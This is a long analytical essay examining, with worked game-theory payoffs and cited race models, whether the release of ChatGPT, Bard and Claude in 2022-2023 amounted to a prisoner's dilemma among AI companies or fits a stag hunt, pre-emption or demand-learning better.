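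Bard's effect on users also depends on what they would have used otherwise. By January 2023, start-ups such as You.com and Perplexity were offering chatbots for searching the web, and by April ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Someone who asked Bard for medical advice in March might have asked ChatGPT if Bard had not existed. If Bard was safer than its competitors, its launch could have made that person slightly better off, even though Google had lowered its own standards to launch it. But many people trusted Google's name and would never have tried a start-up's chatbot, and for them Bard was an additional risk.

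Some people in the industry thought that early release made the technology safer in the long run, since developers could learn from the public's complaints. Bing offers some support for this. Before the launch, Microsoft's specialists had warned about disinformation, false answers and damage to critical thinking, but Microsoft restricted the chatbot because of its hostility in long conversations, which was not among the early warnings that the Times described. More time for the reviewers might not have revealed this problem, but a larger closed test might have, and it would have exposed fewer people to the hostility.

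Amodei worried in 2022 that a launch would start a race to build bigger systems. The money companies spent afterward is more relevant to that worry than the errors of the first chatbots, which have almost no bearing on it. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, according to Fortune, and Google moved whole teams onto AI products. Both decisions probably brought more powerful models closer. But Nadella had backed OpenAI since 2019 and had told his product teams to adopt its technology the summer before ChatGPT launched, so Microsoft would probably have spent a good part of that money anyway.

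## Was releasing a chatbot a dominant strategy?

Amodei feared that releasing Claude would start a race. OpenAI's release started one anyway, and Anthropic joined it within four months. In a May 2024 interview, Amodei compared his decision to a prisoner's dilemma, but the explanation of what the market rewards and punishes is in the words of the interviewer, Perrigo. Amodei himself is quoted as saying, "I don't want us to be in this impossible prisoner's dilemma." He wanted to change the industry so that everyone had an incentive to do the right thing.

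Amodei seems to have been talking loosely about incentives, and it would be unfair to treat a remark to a journalist as a formal claim. But people now use the comparison to explain what the companies did, and that explanation depends on claims we can check.

### The case that it was

Suppose first that a company's rivals are all holding back. ChatGPT's success suggests how much the company could gain by releasing. OpenAI quickly attracted users and a large new investment from Microsoft. Three years later it reported 800 million weekly users, and Goldman wrote that many of them treated ChatGPT as another name for AI. Google or Anthropic might have had some of these gains by launching in the summer of 2022.

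Once a rival has released a chatbot, a company that holds back loses users to it and may soon lose investors and staff as well. Even Anthropic, which had the strongest declared reasons to wait, was soon selling Claude. Google had kept its chatbots from the public for almost three years, then released one within four months of ChatGPT's launch, as we might expect if it had been tempted to do so all along.

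On this view, each company did better by releasing a chatbot regardless of what the others did, and together they produced a race that the more cautious ones had not wanted. The commercial half of the argument is probably right about OpenAI, but it is less convincing for Google and Anthropic, which waited.

### Why did Google and Anthropic wait?

If releasing a chatbot had been a dominant strategy for Google and Anthropic, neither would have had a reason to wait for another company to go first. Yet Google had a working chatbot by January 2020 and Anthropic had one by the summer of 2022, and neither released it before ChatGPT. The simplest conclusion is that neither company, considering all its motives, thought at the time that releasing its chatbot was better than holding it back.

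Defenders of the dilemma can reply that the companies misjudged what they would gain from a release. Shazeer said Google didn't expect a chatbot to be very popular, and OpenAI's staff bet on a small audience. Suppose that, while the rival holds, holding is worth 3 and releasing is worth 5 if the public loves the chatbot but only 1 if it flops. A company that puts the chance of success at 90% expects 4.6 from a release, so it releases, while one that puts the chance at 20% expects 1.8 and holds. The two choices are equally good at 50%.

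This reply explains Google's conduct well, but if Google's executives thought a release would probably go badly, they weren't resisting a temptation, and the prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain why they waited or why they stopped waiting. The reply fits Anthropic less well. Perrigo writes that Amodei saw the possible rewards, and Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes employees who wanted to wait because they worried about what would happen if Claude succeeded. But both accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when people could easily believe they had expected it.

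Another reply is that the companies were cooperating in a game they expected to play many times. Suppose two companies face the same choice every few months, and each holds until the other releases, then releases in every later round. With the payoffs used earlier, each company gets 3 per round while both hold. A company that releases first gets 5 in that round and 1 in each round afterwards, so it gains 2 once and then loses 2 every round. Holding is better if the company values a payoff in the next round at more than half the same payoff today. Companies that plan to compete for years could easily meet that condition.

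But such cooperation depends on each side knowing what the other is doing and expecting a response. Anthropic apparently hadn't told its rivals that it was waiting, and Google didn't respond when Meta released a chatbot. The plan that Branwen says he heard from Amodei, to match other companies' public models but not exceed them, looks like a strategy for a repeated game, but it couldn't restrain rivals who had never heard of it. A first launch is also hard to repeat, because no later agreement can make chatbots unfamiliar to a public that has already used a good one. If the companies were cooperating in this way, releasing was dominant only in a single round, not in the longer game.

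Releasing was more plausibly dominant only in commercial terms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Suppose Anthropic counts a race as a loss of 3, whoever starts it. Subtracting that loss from the money it would make gives these payoffs.

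| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic holds** | 3 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| **Anthropic releases** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Anthropic now does better to hold while its rival holds, and to release once its rival has released, which matches what it did in 2022 and 2023. This also makes sense of Amodei's remark to Perrigo, since the market alone would still have rewarded Anthropic for releasing in either case. But the dilemma then applies only to a hypothetical Anthropic that cares about nothing but money. The real company had another motive, which is supposed to be why it waited.

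It is harder to argue that releasing a chatbot was a dominant strategy for Google, even if only commercial payoffs count, because many of its reasons for waiting, such as protecting its reputation, were commercial. Its executives doubted that an early release would be profitable.

Amodei planned to escape the dilemma by starting a "race to the top". Perrigo describes Anthropic's hope that its Responsible Scaling Policy would press competitors to make similar promises, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later did. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, setting a good example is useless, because a rival does best by taking advantage of it. Anthropic must have believed either that its rivals cared about more than money, or that customers, employees and governments could make restraint worthwhile.

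### Should news about a rival have mattered?

Confessing is a dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma because a prisoner does better by confessing whatever his partner does. Learning that his partner has confessed should therefore not change his decision. Yet OpenAI reportedly hurried after hearing a rumour about Claude, Google changed its plans within days of ChatGPT's launch, and Amodei says Anthropic released Claude because somebody else had gone first. Taken alone, Google's code red is evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, even though people often cite it as proof of one. A company that had always done better by releasing would have had little to reconsider.

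However, Google learned from ChatGPT's launch both that a rival had released a chatbot and that the public liked chatbots enough to forgive their mistakes. If the public's reaction raised Google's estimate of success from 20% to 90%, then by the earlier arithmetic Google would have done better to release even if OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT the following week. Releasing may therefore have become a dominant strategy for Google only in December 2022. Pichai's later comment that the "window had shifted" fits this reading.

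Meta's BlenderBot helps a little to distinguish the two kinds of news. Google learned from it that a large rival had released a chatbot, but saw no great public demand and carried on as before, so a rival's release alone evidently wasn't enough to change its plans. But Google got both kinds of news from ChatGPT, and we can't say how much of its reaction was due to each.

The rumour about Claude is a clearer case, because OpenAI couldn't learn from it whether the public would like a chatbot. If the rumour did bring the launch forward, OpenAI's choice of date depended on what it expected Anthropic to do. Waiting until March 2023 for a more finished product may have been better if Anthropic was also waiting, but launching in November was better if Anthropic was about to launch, so neither date was dominant.

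Releasing a chatbot at some point in 2023 may still have been OpenAI's dominant strategy, since it would probably have done so without the rumour. This could be true even if OpenAI watched its rivals to decide when to release it.

### What followers can show

Google and Anthropic both released chatbots after OpenAI did. This is fairly good evidence that releasing was each company's best reply to a release, but for it to be a dominant strategy, it must also have been their best choice if OpenAI had waited. Adding more companies that launched after OpenAI, such as Baidu, doesn't help, because their launches don't show what they would have done in that case.

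The executives' later statements are the only direct evidence on that point, and they differ. NDTV quotes Amodei as saying "we waited, someone else did", after which Anthropic felt free to release. Amodei is the person best known for comparing the episode to a prisoner's dilemma, but his account describes a company with no dominant strategy, since Anthropic preferred to hold back while others did and to release once others had.

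Pichai's claim that Google would have launched a few months later "in a different world" fits a prisoner's dilemma better, because it implies that Google would have released a chatbot even without ChatGPT. But he was imagining an improved product, because he thought the chatbot of 2022 wasn't good enough. By his account, Google was right to hold in November 2022 and would have been right to release some time in 2023, whatever its rivals did, because the product would have improved by then.

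Claude's launch date is also weak evidence that full release was Anthropic's best reply to ChatGPT. In March 2023, Claude was open only to users whom Anthropic approved, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The general public got access with Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic may have lacked the staff and computers to serve everyone at once, or it may have preferred to open access gradually. If it preferred a gradual opening, full release wasn't its best choice during those months, even though a rival had already released a chatbot.

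### What did holding back cost?

The prisoner's dilemma is an appealing explanation partly because waiting was so expensive. Amodei thought the delay had been very expensive for Anthropic, and ChatGPT's figures support him on how much there was to gain. Goldman reported that OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025. Google's rival chatbot, Gemini, the successor to Bard, had grown rapidly to 650 million monthly users by that October. The gap between that and ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is wider than it looks, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user but would add little to a weekly figure.

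OpenAI's advantage was less secure in other respects. Quartz (2025) compared the contest to musical chairs. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models that matched the performance of OpenAI's at what it said was a fraction of the cost. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, its odds of having the best model fell from 75% to 14% in an hour on prediction markets. Google released Gemini 3 in November and immediately added it to its search engine and other products.

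On 1 December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch had alarmed Google, Altman declared his own code red at OpenAI. Google had caught up enough to alarm OpenAI. Altman told staff that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and postponed other work, including the company's advertising plans, so that more people could improve the chatbot.

Some of Google's worst setbacks during its recovery came from products it had released. Users complained of historically inaccurate images after it launched the first Gemini model in December 2023, and its AI-written search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. Too much restraint in 2022 did not cause those failures. If anything, they suggest that Google's earlier worries about its reputation had been reasonable.

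Anthropic's fortunes changed even more. Its valuation rose over successive funding rounds from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the last round put it above OpenAI for the first time.

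Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* explains that this figure includes stock options and restricted shares, and that the value without them was about $1.1 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest target for its own private valuation as $1.25 trillion. Which company was worth more by then therefore depends partly on whether one counts Anthropic's options and restricted shares.

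Anthropic's current worth of $1.5 trillion doesn't show whether the delay cost it money, because we don't know what the company would be worth if it had launched earlier. If an earlier launch would have made it a $2 trillion company, the delay cost it $500 billion. If an earlier launch would have left it at $1.2 trillion, the delay made it $300 billion richer.

Too much happened in between for us to estimate the missing figure. Amazon committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and supplied much of its computing power. In May 2025 Anthropic made Claude Code, its tool for programmers, generally available, and the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) credits that product with taking the company past OpenAI. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to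 $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. This fourteenfold rise must have had mostly recent causes, since it began two years after the delay ended.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and attributed the slowdown partly to models that had compared poorly with its rivals'. He expected growth to pick up again with a better model. Because growth can change this much in a single quarter, the effect of launching a few months late in 2022 would be very hard to detect four years later.

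The delay may even have brought in some business. Singh suggests that because ChatGPT had already attracted the public, Anthropic looked for customers in workplaces, for instance through Notion's office software. Semafor thought that Anthropic's image as the responsible start-up appealed strongly to American corporations, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* made a similar case. If they are right, withholding Claude helped build a reputation that later attracted customers. But Semafor also stressed that Claude was extremely good at writing code, and a careful company with a poor model would presumably have won few customers.

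The months of delay also didn't all hurt Anthropic equally. After ChatGPT launched, each further month might have lost Anthropic customers, but first place was already gone. Launching first might also have achieved less for Anthropic than it did for OpenAI. Meta's chatbot was available to the public well before ChatGPT and gained no lasting lead, and Anthropic, with about fifty people, might have struggled to serve a million users within a week.

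### The company that never released

These comparisons all concern companies that released a few months late. To find out whether releasing was a dominant strategy, we would also need to know what happens to a company that refuses to release for years while its rivals sell chatbots, and neither Google nor Anthropic tried that.

Anthropic would probably have found it very hard not to release a product. Even in 2024, when it was selling Claude, Perrigo thought it unclear how the company would pay for its future models. He suggested it might raise money from investors who could demand concessions, sell more aggressively, take government funding (Amodei said he was open to this), or be taken over by a larger competitor. Without a product, it would have had fewer choices. It might have survived as a small research laboratory, but without the expensive models it thought its safety research needed.

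Google could have held out much longer, because its search engine was so profitable. It could also have used its language models inside search or sold them to other businesses without offering the public a chatbot. We don't know how many people would have left Google for ChatGPT in the meantime. The forecast that its search business would collapse is plausible, but Google responded too soon for anyone to test it.

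Several other outcomes that matter to the argument are also missing from the record. Each case was similar but differed in an important way.

| Outcome that nobody observed | Nearest thing that happened | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Google launches first while the others hold | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Google had a much larger reputation to lose |
| Anthropic launches first while the others hold | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | OpenAI had Microsoft's support and more experience of public launches |
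| Every company holds, knowing how popular chatbots are | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all hold in the summer of 2022 | Nobody knew how popular they would be |
| Google or Anthropic holds for years after ChatGPT | Both wait until March 2023 | The wait lasted less than four months |

Knowing how the companies would have behaved in the third case would be especially useful. Before ChatGPT, a company could hold back partly because it doubted that it was giving up much. If every company had known the size of the market and still held back, we could be much more confident that they preferred restraint. If one had released a chatbot at once, we would have stronger evidence of a prisoner's dilemma than the actual history can provide.

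### Was everyone worse off?

Even if releasing had been the dominant strategy for every company, this would have been a prisoner's dilemma only if they had all preferred no releases to everyone releasing. Financially, that is hard to believe of OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI had little revenue before it launched ChatGPT. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year, according to the Hindustan Times. Neither could have grown like this if every developer had kept its chatbot private.

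Google is the most likely to have preferred the old arrangement. It dominated search, and ChatGPT forced it to spend heavily to defend a business that had seemed safe. But its executives doubted that launching first would be worth the risk. Google therefore fits the dilemma's condition of shared losses fairly well but its condition of dominance poorly, while the reverse is true of OpenAI.

Whether the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the race affected them, not the public, because the public isn't one of the players. Two shops that keep undercutting each other's prices may be in a prisoner's dilemma even though their customers benefit. Conversely, a race between AI companies could make all of them rich while endangering everybody else. Governments would have good reason to stop such a race, but it would not be a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies would not regret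 the result.

Anthropic might regret the race for reasons other than money. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" from its technology in its share prospectus and devoted 80 of the 261 pages to risks. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in such a document, but Amodei had been saying much the same for years. The launch Anthropic had feared also brought it a benefit by its own standards of safety. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the dangers that worried Amodei, and in July 2023 Amodei explained them to the United States Senate.

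In a prisoner's dilemma, releasing would be each company's best choice whatever the others did, yet all of them would be worse off than if all had held back. Both conditions must hold under the same set of payoffs, but the argument tends to use a different set for each. If only money counts, releasing looks dominant, at least for OpenAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic did very well when everyone released. If the fear of a race counts for enough, mutual release looks worse than mutual restraint, but releasing is no longer dominant for a company with that fear.

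Such payoffs are possible. Suppose chatbots are so profitable that each company makes 4 when both release, while the other amounts stay at 5 for releasing alone, 3 each when both hold, and 0 for holding while the rival releases. Suppose each company also counts a race as a loss of *c*, whoever starts it. Releasing alone is then worth 5 − *c*, which beats the 3 from both holding only if *c* is less than 2. Both releasing is worth 4 − *c* to each, which is worse than both holding only if *c* is more than 1. If the rival releases, releasing is always better, because 4 − *c* is more than 0 − *c*. So a company that puts the loss between 1 and 2 is in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by releasing whatever its rival does, but is worse off when both release than when both hold.

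OpenAI's leaders may have felt this way in 2022, since their mission gave them a reason to dislike races and they launched anyway. Anthropic's leaders probably didn't. If Amodei expected the other companies to keep holding and still chose to hold, he must have put the harm from a race above 2.

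## Which other explanations fit the same events?

If a company dislikes a race as much as Amodei apparently did, it is in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is one of at least four alternatives to the prisoner's dilemma in which every company ends up releasing a chatbot. The payoffs used here are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

### A stag hunt that a rumour ended

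Suppose two companies each get 5 if both hold and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A company then does better by holding if its rival is certain to hold (5 rather than 3), and by releasing if its rival is certain to release (1 rather than 0). Both holding and both releasing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither company would gain by changing only its own choice.

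The company usually has to guess what its rival will do. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds, holding is worth 5*p* and releasing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding is therefore better only if the chance that the rival holds is greater than one-third.

If a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will hold, it expects a payoff of 4 from holding and 2.6 from releasing, so it holds. If a rumour cuts its estimate to 20%, it expects 1 from holding and 1.4 from releasing, so it releases. Its rival then releases too, and both get 1, though both would still have preferred to go on holding.

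Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made the same kind of calculation while working at OpenAI. Their two options were developing AI responsibly and cutting corners, but they counted a willingness to delay a release as part of responsible development. They found five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more confidence that others will cooperate
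- a larger gain when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone
- a smaller gain from taking advantage of others
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates

The payoffs above show how much these can matter. If the payoff for holding alone is 0.5 instead of 0, holding is worthwhile for a company that thinks its rival is at least 20% likely to hold. If the payoff for releasing alone is 4 instead of 3, that threshold is 50%.

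Askell and her co-authors also defined a collective action problem more loosely than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. Their definition requires only that each party thinks it will do better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. A stag hunt in which the players distrust each other therefore qualifies. Many people who call the chatbot race a prisoner's dilemma may only mean that it is a collective action problem in this looser sense.

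Anthropic apparently gave its rivals no reason to trust it to keep holding back, and a private assurance might not have helped much. Rosenstock (2023) explains in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a statement of good intentions can't reassure anyone by itself, because a company without those intentions can make it too. An assurance works only if it requires a sacrifice or is hard to fake.

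The stag hunt fits Anthropic well if we believe Amodei's account. The main difficulty is the conduct of OpenAI, which heard the rumour. In a stag hunt, a rumour can end restraint only if the company that hears it had preferred both companies to hold back. OpenAI's record of public releases suggests that it would have launched a chatbot before long even if it had been sure that Anthropic would hold back.

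### Two launches already on the way

Pre-emption requires much less of OpenAI. On this explanation, both companies meant to release a chatbot eventually, and the rumour only changed the date.

Suppose a November launch is worth 6 to OpenAI and a March launch is worth 10, because the product will be better by then. The first company to launch gets another 8. If Anthropic has no launch planned, OpenAI gets 14 by launching in November and 18 by launching in March, so it waits. If Anthropic is going to launch in January, OpenAI still gets 14 in November but only 10 in March, so it launches in November. OpenAI should launch in November whenever it thinks Anthropic is more than 50% likely to launch before March.

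In both the stag hunt and pre-emption explanations, OpenAI launched because of the rumour. If Anthropic had made a convincing promise, the stag hunt explanation implies that OpenAI would have kept its chatbot private for as long as it trusted that promise, while the pre-emption explanation implies that it would have launched a more finished product in March.

The main evidence against pre-emption is that OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT. If Altman expected as little, he can't have thought that being first was worth much. If the bonus for being first is 1 instead of 8, OpenAI gets 7 by launching in November and at least 10 by launching in March, so launching early isn't worthwhile whatever rumours it hears about Anthropic.

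Pre-emption also explains less about the companies that followed, since OpenAI had launched first. It may explain when Google announced Bard, but not why Google launched it.

### How much was it worth to be first?

How much a company gains by being first can determine which game the companies are playing. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled two firms that can each release an AI product in one period, or test it privately and decide in the next whether to release it. A firm that releases an unsafe product has to pay for part of the harm. The public learns whether a product is safe as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm can then withdraw it. If one firm releases a safe product first and the other follows, the first keeps more than half the market.

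Choi and colleagues distinguish two incentives to release early. They call the incentive pre-emption when the rival is waiting and the fear of missing out when the rival is also releasing. These correspond to the left-hand and right-hand columns of the earlier payoff table.

Suppose that private tests always detect an unsafe product, and that a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm with the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs it 100. There is a 55% chance that both firms' products are unsafe and a 45% chance that both are safe. A firm that releases alone without testing expects to lose 10 in the first period (45 − 55 = −10), but it may still release to gain a larger share of the market in the second. With these numbers, the model gives the following payoffs over both periods.

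| First firm's later market share | Both wait | Release alone | Both release | Wait alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 26 | 17.5 | 9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 65% | 22.5 | 19.25 | 17.5 | 15.75 | Stag hunt |
| 55% | 22.5 | 14.75 | 17.5 | 20.25 | Waiting is dominant |

In the first row, a firm that releases alone loses 10 at first, then has a 45% chance of earning 80, which is worth 36. Its expected total is 26, compared with 22.5 if both firms wait. If its rival releases, it gets 17.5 by releasing too and only 9 by waiting. Releasing is therefore the dominant choice, though both firms would do better if both waited. Cutting the later share of the firm that releases first to 65% makes the game a stag hunt, and cutting it to 55% removes any reason to release early.

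Nobody in 2022 knew which row was closest to the truth. Askell and colleagues had already pointed out that being first isn't always an advantage. The first company may gain customers who find it inconvenient to switch, and it gets early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. But a follower can copy the leader's work, learn about the market from its experience and wait for clearer regulation. Some of the economists they cite think followers often have the larger advantage.

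The model also leaves out uncertainty about earnings, which mattered in 2022. Its two firms don't know whether their products are safe, but they know how much a safe product will earn. Google's executives seem to have been unsure about both.

### Google had more to lose

So far the two companies have had the same payoffs, but Google had a very profitable search business to protect and OpenAI had little revenue. The table below gives them unequal payoffs, with Google's first in each cell.

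| | OpenAI holds | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Google holds** | 5, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Google releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |

If Google holds, OpenAI gets 4 by releasing and 1 by holding. If Google releases, OpenAI gets 2 by releasing and 0 by holding. OpenAI therefore does better by releasing, whatever Google does. Google does better by holding if OpenAI holds (5 rather than 2), but by releasing if OpenAI releases (1 rather than 0). Google can work out that OpenAI will release, so it releases too.

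OpenAI gets a payoff of 2 when both release and only 1 when both hold, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI gained by ending the old arrangement, and Google lost something it valued. Even an enforceable agreement to hold would have failed, because OpenAI would have had no reason to sign it.

Google might have offered OpenAI something in return for holding back. If the payoffs are sums of money, Google would gain 4 by going back to mutual holding and OpenAI would lose 1, so any payment between 1 and 4 would leave both better off. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation becomes more likely in such cases if the players can redistribute the gains. But they add that antitrust law exists to prevent collusion that harms consumers, and paying a start-up to keep its product off the market would be an obvious example of such collusion.

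Microsoft's behaviour fits this explanation too, since it had much less to lose than Google from changing how people search.

The explanation fits Google's reaction to Meta less well. With these payoffs, Google should have released a chatbot as soon as a rival did, yet it carried on as before when Meta released BlenderBot. We could reply that BlenderBot wasn't good enough to take users from Google, so Google's payoff from not releasing was still almost 5. But there is little direct evidence that Google valued a world without chatbots that highly, since protecting search advertising is the least well documented of its motives.

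### Google learned that people wanted chatbots

Google may have decided to release a chatbot simply because it learned that chatbots were popular. Suppose a successful chatbot would bring the company 20 units of value, and releasing any chatbot would do 4 units of damage to its reputation. If Google thinks success is only 10% likely, releasing has an expected value of 2 − 4 = −2, so it holds back. If it thinks success is 90% likely, the expected value is 18 − 4 = 14, so it releases. It should release whenever it puts the chance of success above 20%.

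ChatGPT's launch could have convinced a sceptical company that the public wanted chatbots. Suppose Google thought there was a 10% chance that this demand existed. Suppose also that a launch like OpenAI's would attract a million users within days 90% of the time if the demand existed, and 1% of the time if it didn't. The chance of both demand and a million users is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and the chance of a million users without demand is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Once a launch has attracted that many users, the chance that the demand exists is 9 ÷ 9.9, or about 91%.

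Google also learned that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. If that reduced the harm to its reputation from 4 to 1, releasing a chatbot would be worth 1 even to a company that still put the chance of success at only 10%.

Rivals affect this decision only as a source of information. This fits Google's indifference to BlenderBot and Shazeer's account of its low expectations.

Google's haste is much harder to explain this way. A company that has just discovered a good market, and has no competitors in it, can take its time, but Google changed its plans within days. What it learned from ChatGPT may explain why it decided to release a chatbot, but competition probably explains much of the hurry.

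Learning about demand doesn't explain OpenAI's or Anthropic's decisions well either. The rumour about Claude gave OpenAI no information about what the public wanted. Amodei says he held Claude back because of what might follow if it succeeded, so evidence that chatbots could succeed would have given him another reason to wait.

### Why does chicken fit poorly?

The events don't seem to fit a game of chicken, in which each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival. In that game, the rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot should have made OpenAI more willing to wait, and ChatGPT's launch should have persuaded Google and Anthropic to stay out of the market.

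Trust also makes restraint less likely in a game of chicken, as Askell and colleagues note. The more certain a company is that its rival will hold back, the more reason it has to release. If the companies had been playing chicken, a public promise by Anthropic to keep Claude private would have encouraged OpenAI to launch.

A reversed game of chicken, in which each firm wants the other to release first, comes closer to fitting the events. Choi and colleagues found that this can happen when private tests are unreliable and the two products are very similar, because each firm can learn from the other's release. In the last row of their model's table above, the first firm later keeps 55% of the market. If tests catch an unsafe product only 75% of the time, a firm whose rival waits gets 14.75 by releasing and about 10.5 by also waiting, because it may later release an unsafe product by mistake.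 A firm whose rival releases gets 17.5 by releasing too and 20.25 by waiting to see what happens. One firm therefore goes first, and the other follows only if the first firm's product proves safe.

The order of events in 2022 and 2023 looks similar, since OpenAI released first and Google followed after seeing how the public reacted. But a firm in this game releases early because it expects its rival to wait, whereas OpenAI seems to have released when it did because it feared that Anthropic wouldn't wait.

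### Models of races that everyone fears

Amodei feared a dangerous race to build more powerful AI, and other researchers have modelled such races. Their models mostly concern development or safety precautions, so they don't apply directly to the release of a finished chatbot. But they help show whether a race requires a dominant strategy and how a rumour can affect a race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

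1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
2. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
3. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 for how much it minds losing.

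In this example, the maximum capability is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are two teams with an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams at the same enmity, the risk rises to 80%. If there are two teams with an enmity of 0.5, both take every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

Two teams can drive each other's safety down even if neither has a dominant strategy. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team's best reply to a fully cautious rival is a safety level of about 0.82. The rival's best reply to that is about 0.70, and they continue down in smaller steps until both reach 0.5. Each team cuts its precautions because the other has done so, and both end up in more danger than they wanted. People who describe a "race to the bottom" may mean this process, but it isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

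In the model, the teams are racing from the start. They choose only how careful to be, and none can wait to see whether the others will race. The model therefore can't explain why Google and Anthropic held back, or show whether their restraint would have lasted.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3%. If that month adds a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If it adds a 4% risk, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. Otherwise the danger keeps growing, and the firm that stopped also loses business. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the game can therefore change from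 one where continuing is the dominant strategy to something like a stag hunt.

A firm that wants to stop has to know what its rival is doing. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually do. If they find out too slowly, both may race on until there is a disaster. The same can happen if each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop. But finding out sooner isn't always better, because it can tempt a firm to keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped.

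Stopping for good is a much bigger step than withholding a chatbot for a few months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down, pause and start again while safety research catches up. In this model, a race is the only stable outcome when the risk and the pace of safety research are both low, restraint is the only one when both are high, and either can happen in between. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

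These results help explain why the rumour about Claude could have done so much damage. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% when the teams learn how capable everyone is. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms need to know whether their rivals have stopped. OpenAI reportedly learned that Anthropic had a chatbot project but not that Anthropic was holding it back. OpenAI therefore had some of the information that speeds up a race but lacked the information that might have prevented one.

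Better information might still not have been enough. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled competing laboratories that each bear only part of the danger they create. In the model, three racing laboratories get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule limiting their research. Restraint by a single laboratory doesn't slow the race at all, because the others still gain as much by speeding up. If early 2022 was like this, Anthropic's delay probably gained the world less than the few months Amodei said it had. But Gan assumes that the laboratories are already racing, whereas Amodei hoped to keep a race from starting.

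### Which records could separate them?

The three companies may have acted for different reasons. Pre-emption best explains OpenAI's launch date, if the report of the rumour is right. Learning about demand best explains why Google decided to release a chatbot, but not why it hurried. Anthropic's conduct fits a stag hunt, but only if we trust what Amodei has said since.

These explanations would have been much easier to tell apart if ChatGPT had failed. Google would then have had no reason to change its estimate of demand, so a hurried launch of Bard would have been strong evidence that Google was reacting to OpenAI's decision to release. If Anthropic had still released Claude soon afterwards, that would have suggested that its restraint depended on its rivals' restraint. BlenderBot is the closest example of such a failure, but it may have been too weak to worry either company.

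Company records from 2022 could settle some of these questions, especially those from before 30 November, when nobody knew that ChatGPT would succeed. The table includes the prisoner's dilemma and ordinary chicken for comparison.

| Explanation | Before the launch | On the rumour | After ChatGPT's success | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each company releases as soon as it has a working chatbot | OpenAI has no reason to change its plans | Any company still holding releases, as it would have done anyway | Forecasts showing that Google or Anthropic expected to gain by going first |
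| Stag hunt | Companies hold while they trust their rivals to hold | OpenAI stops trusting Anthropic and releases | Google and Anthropic release because OpenAI has | OpenAI messages about whether it would hold if Anthropic did |
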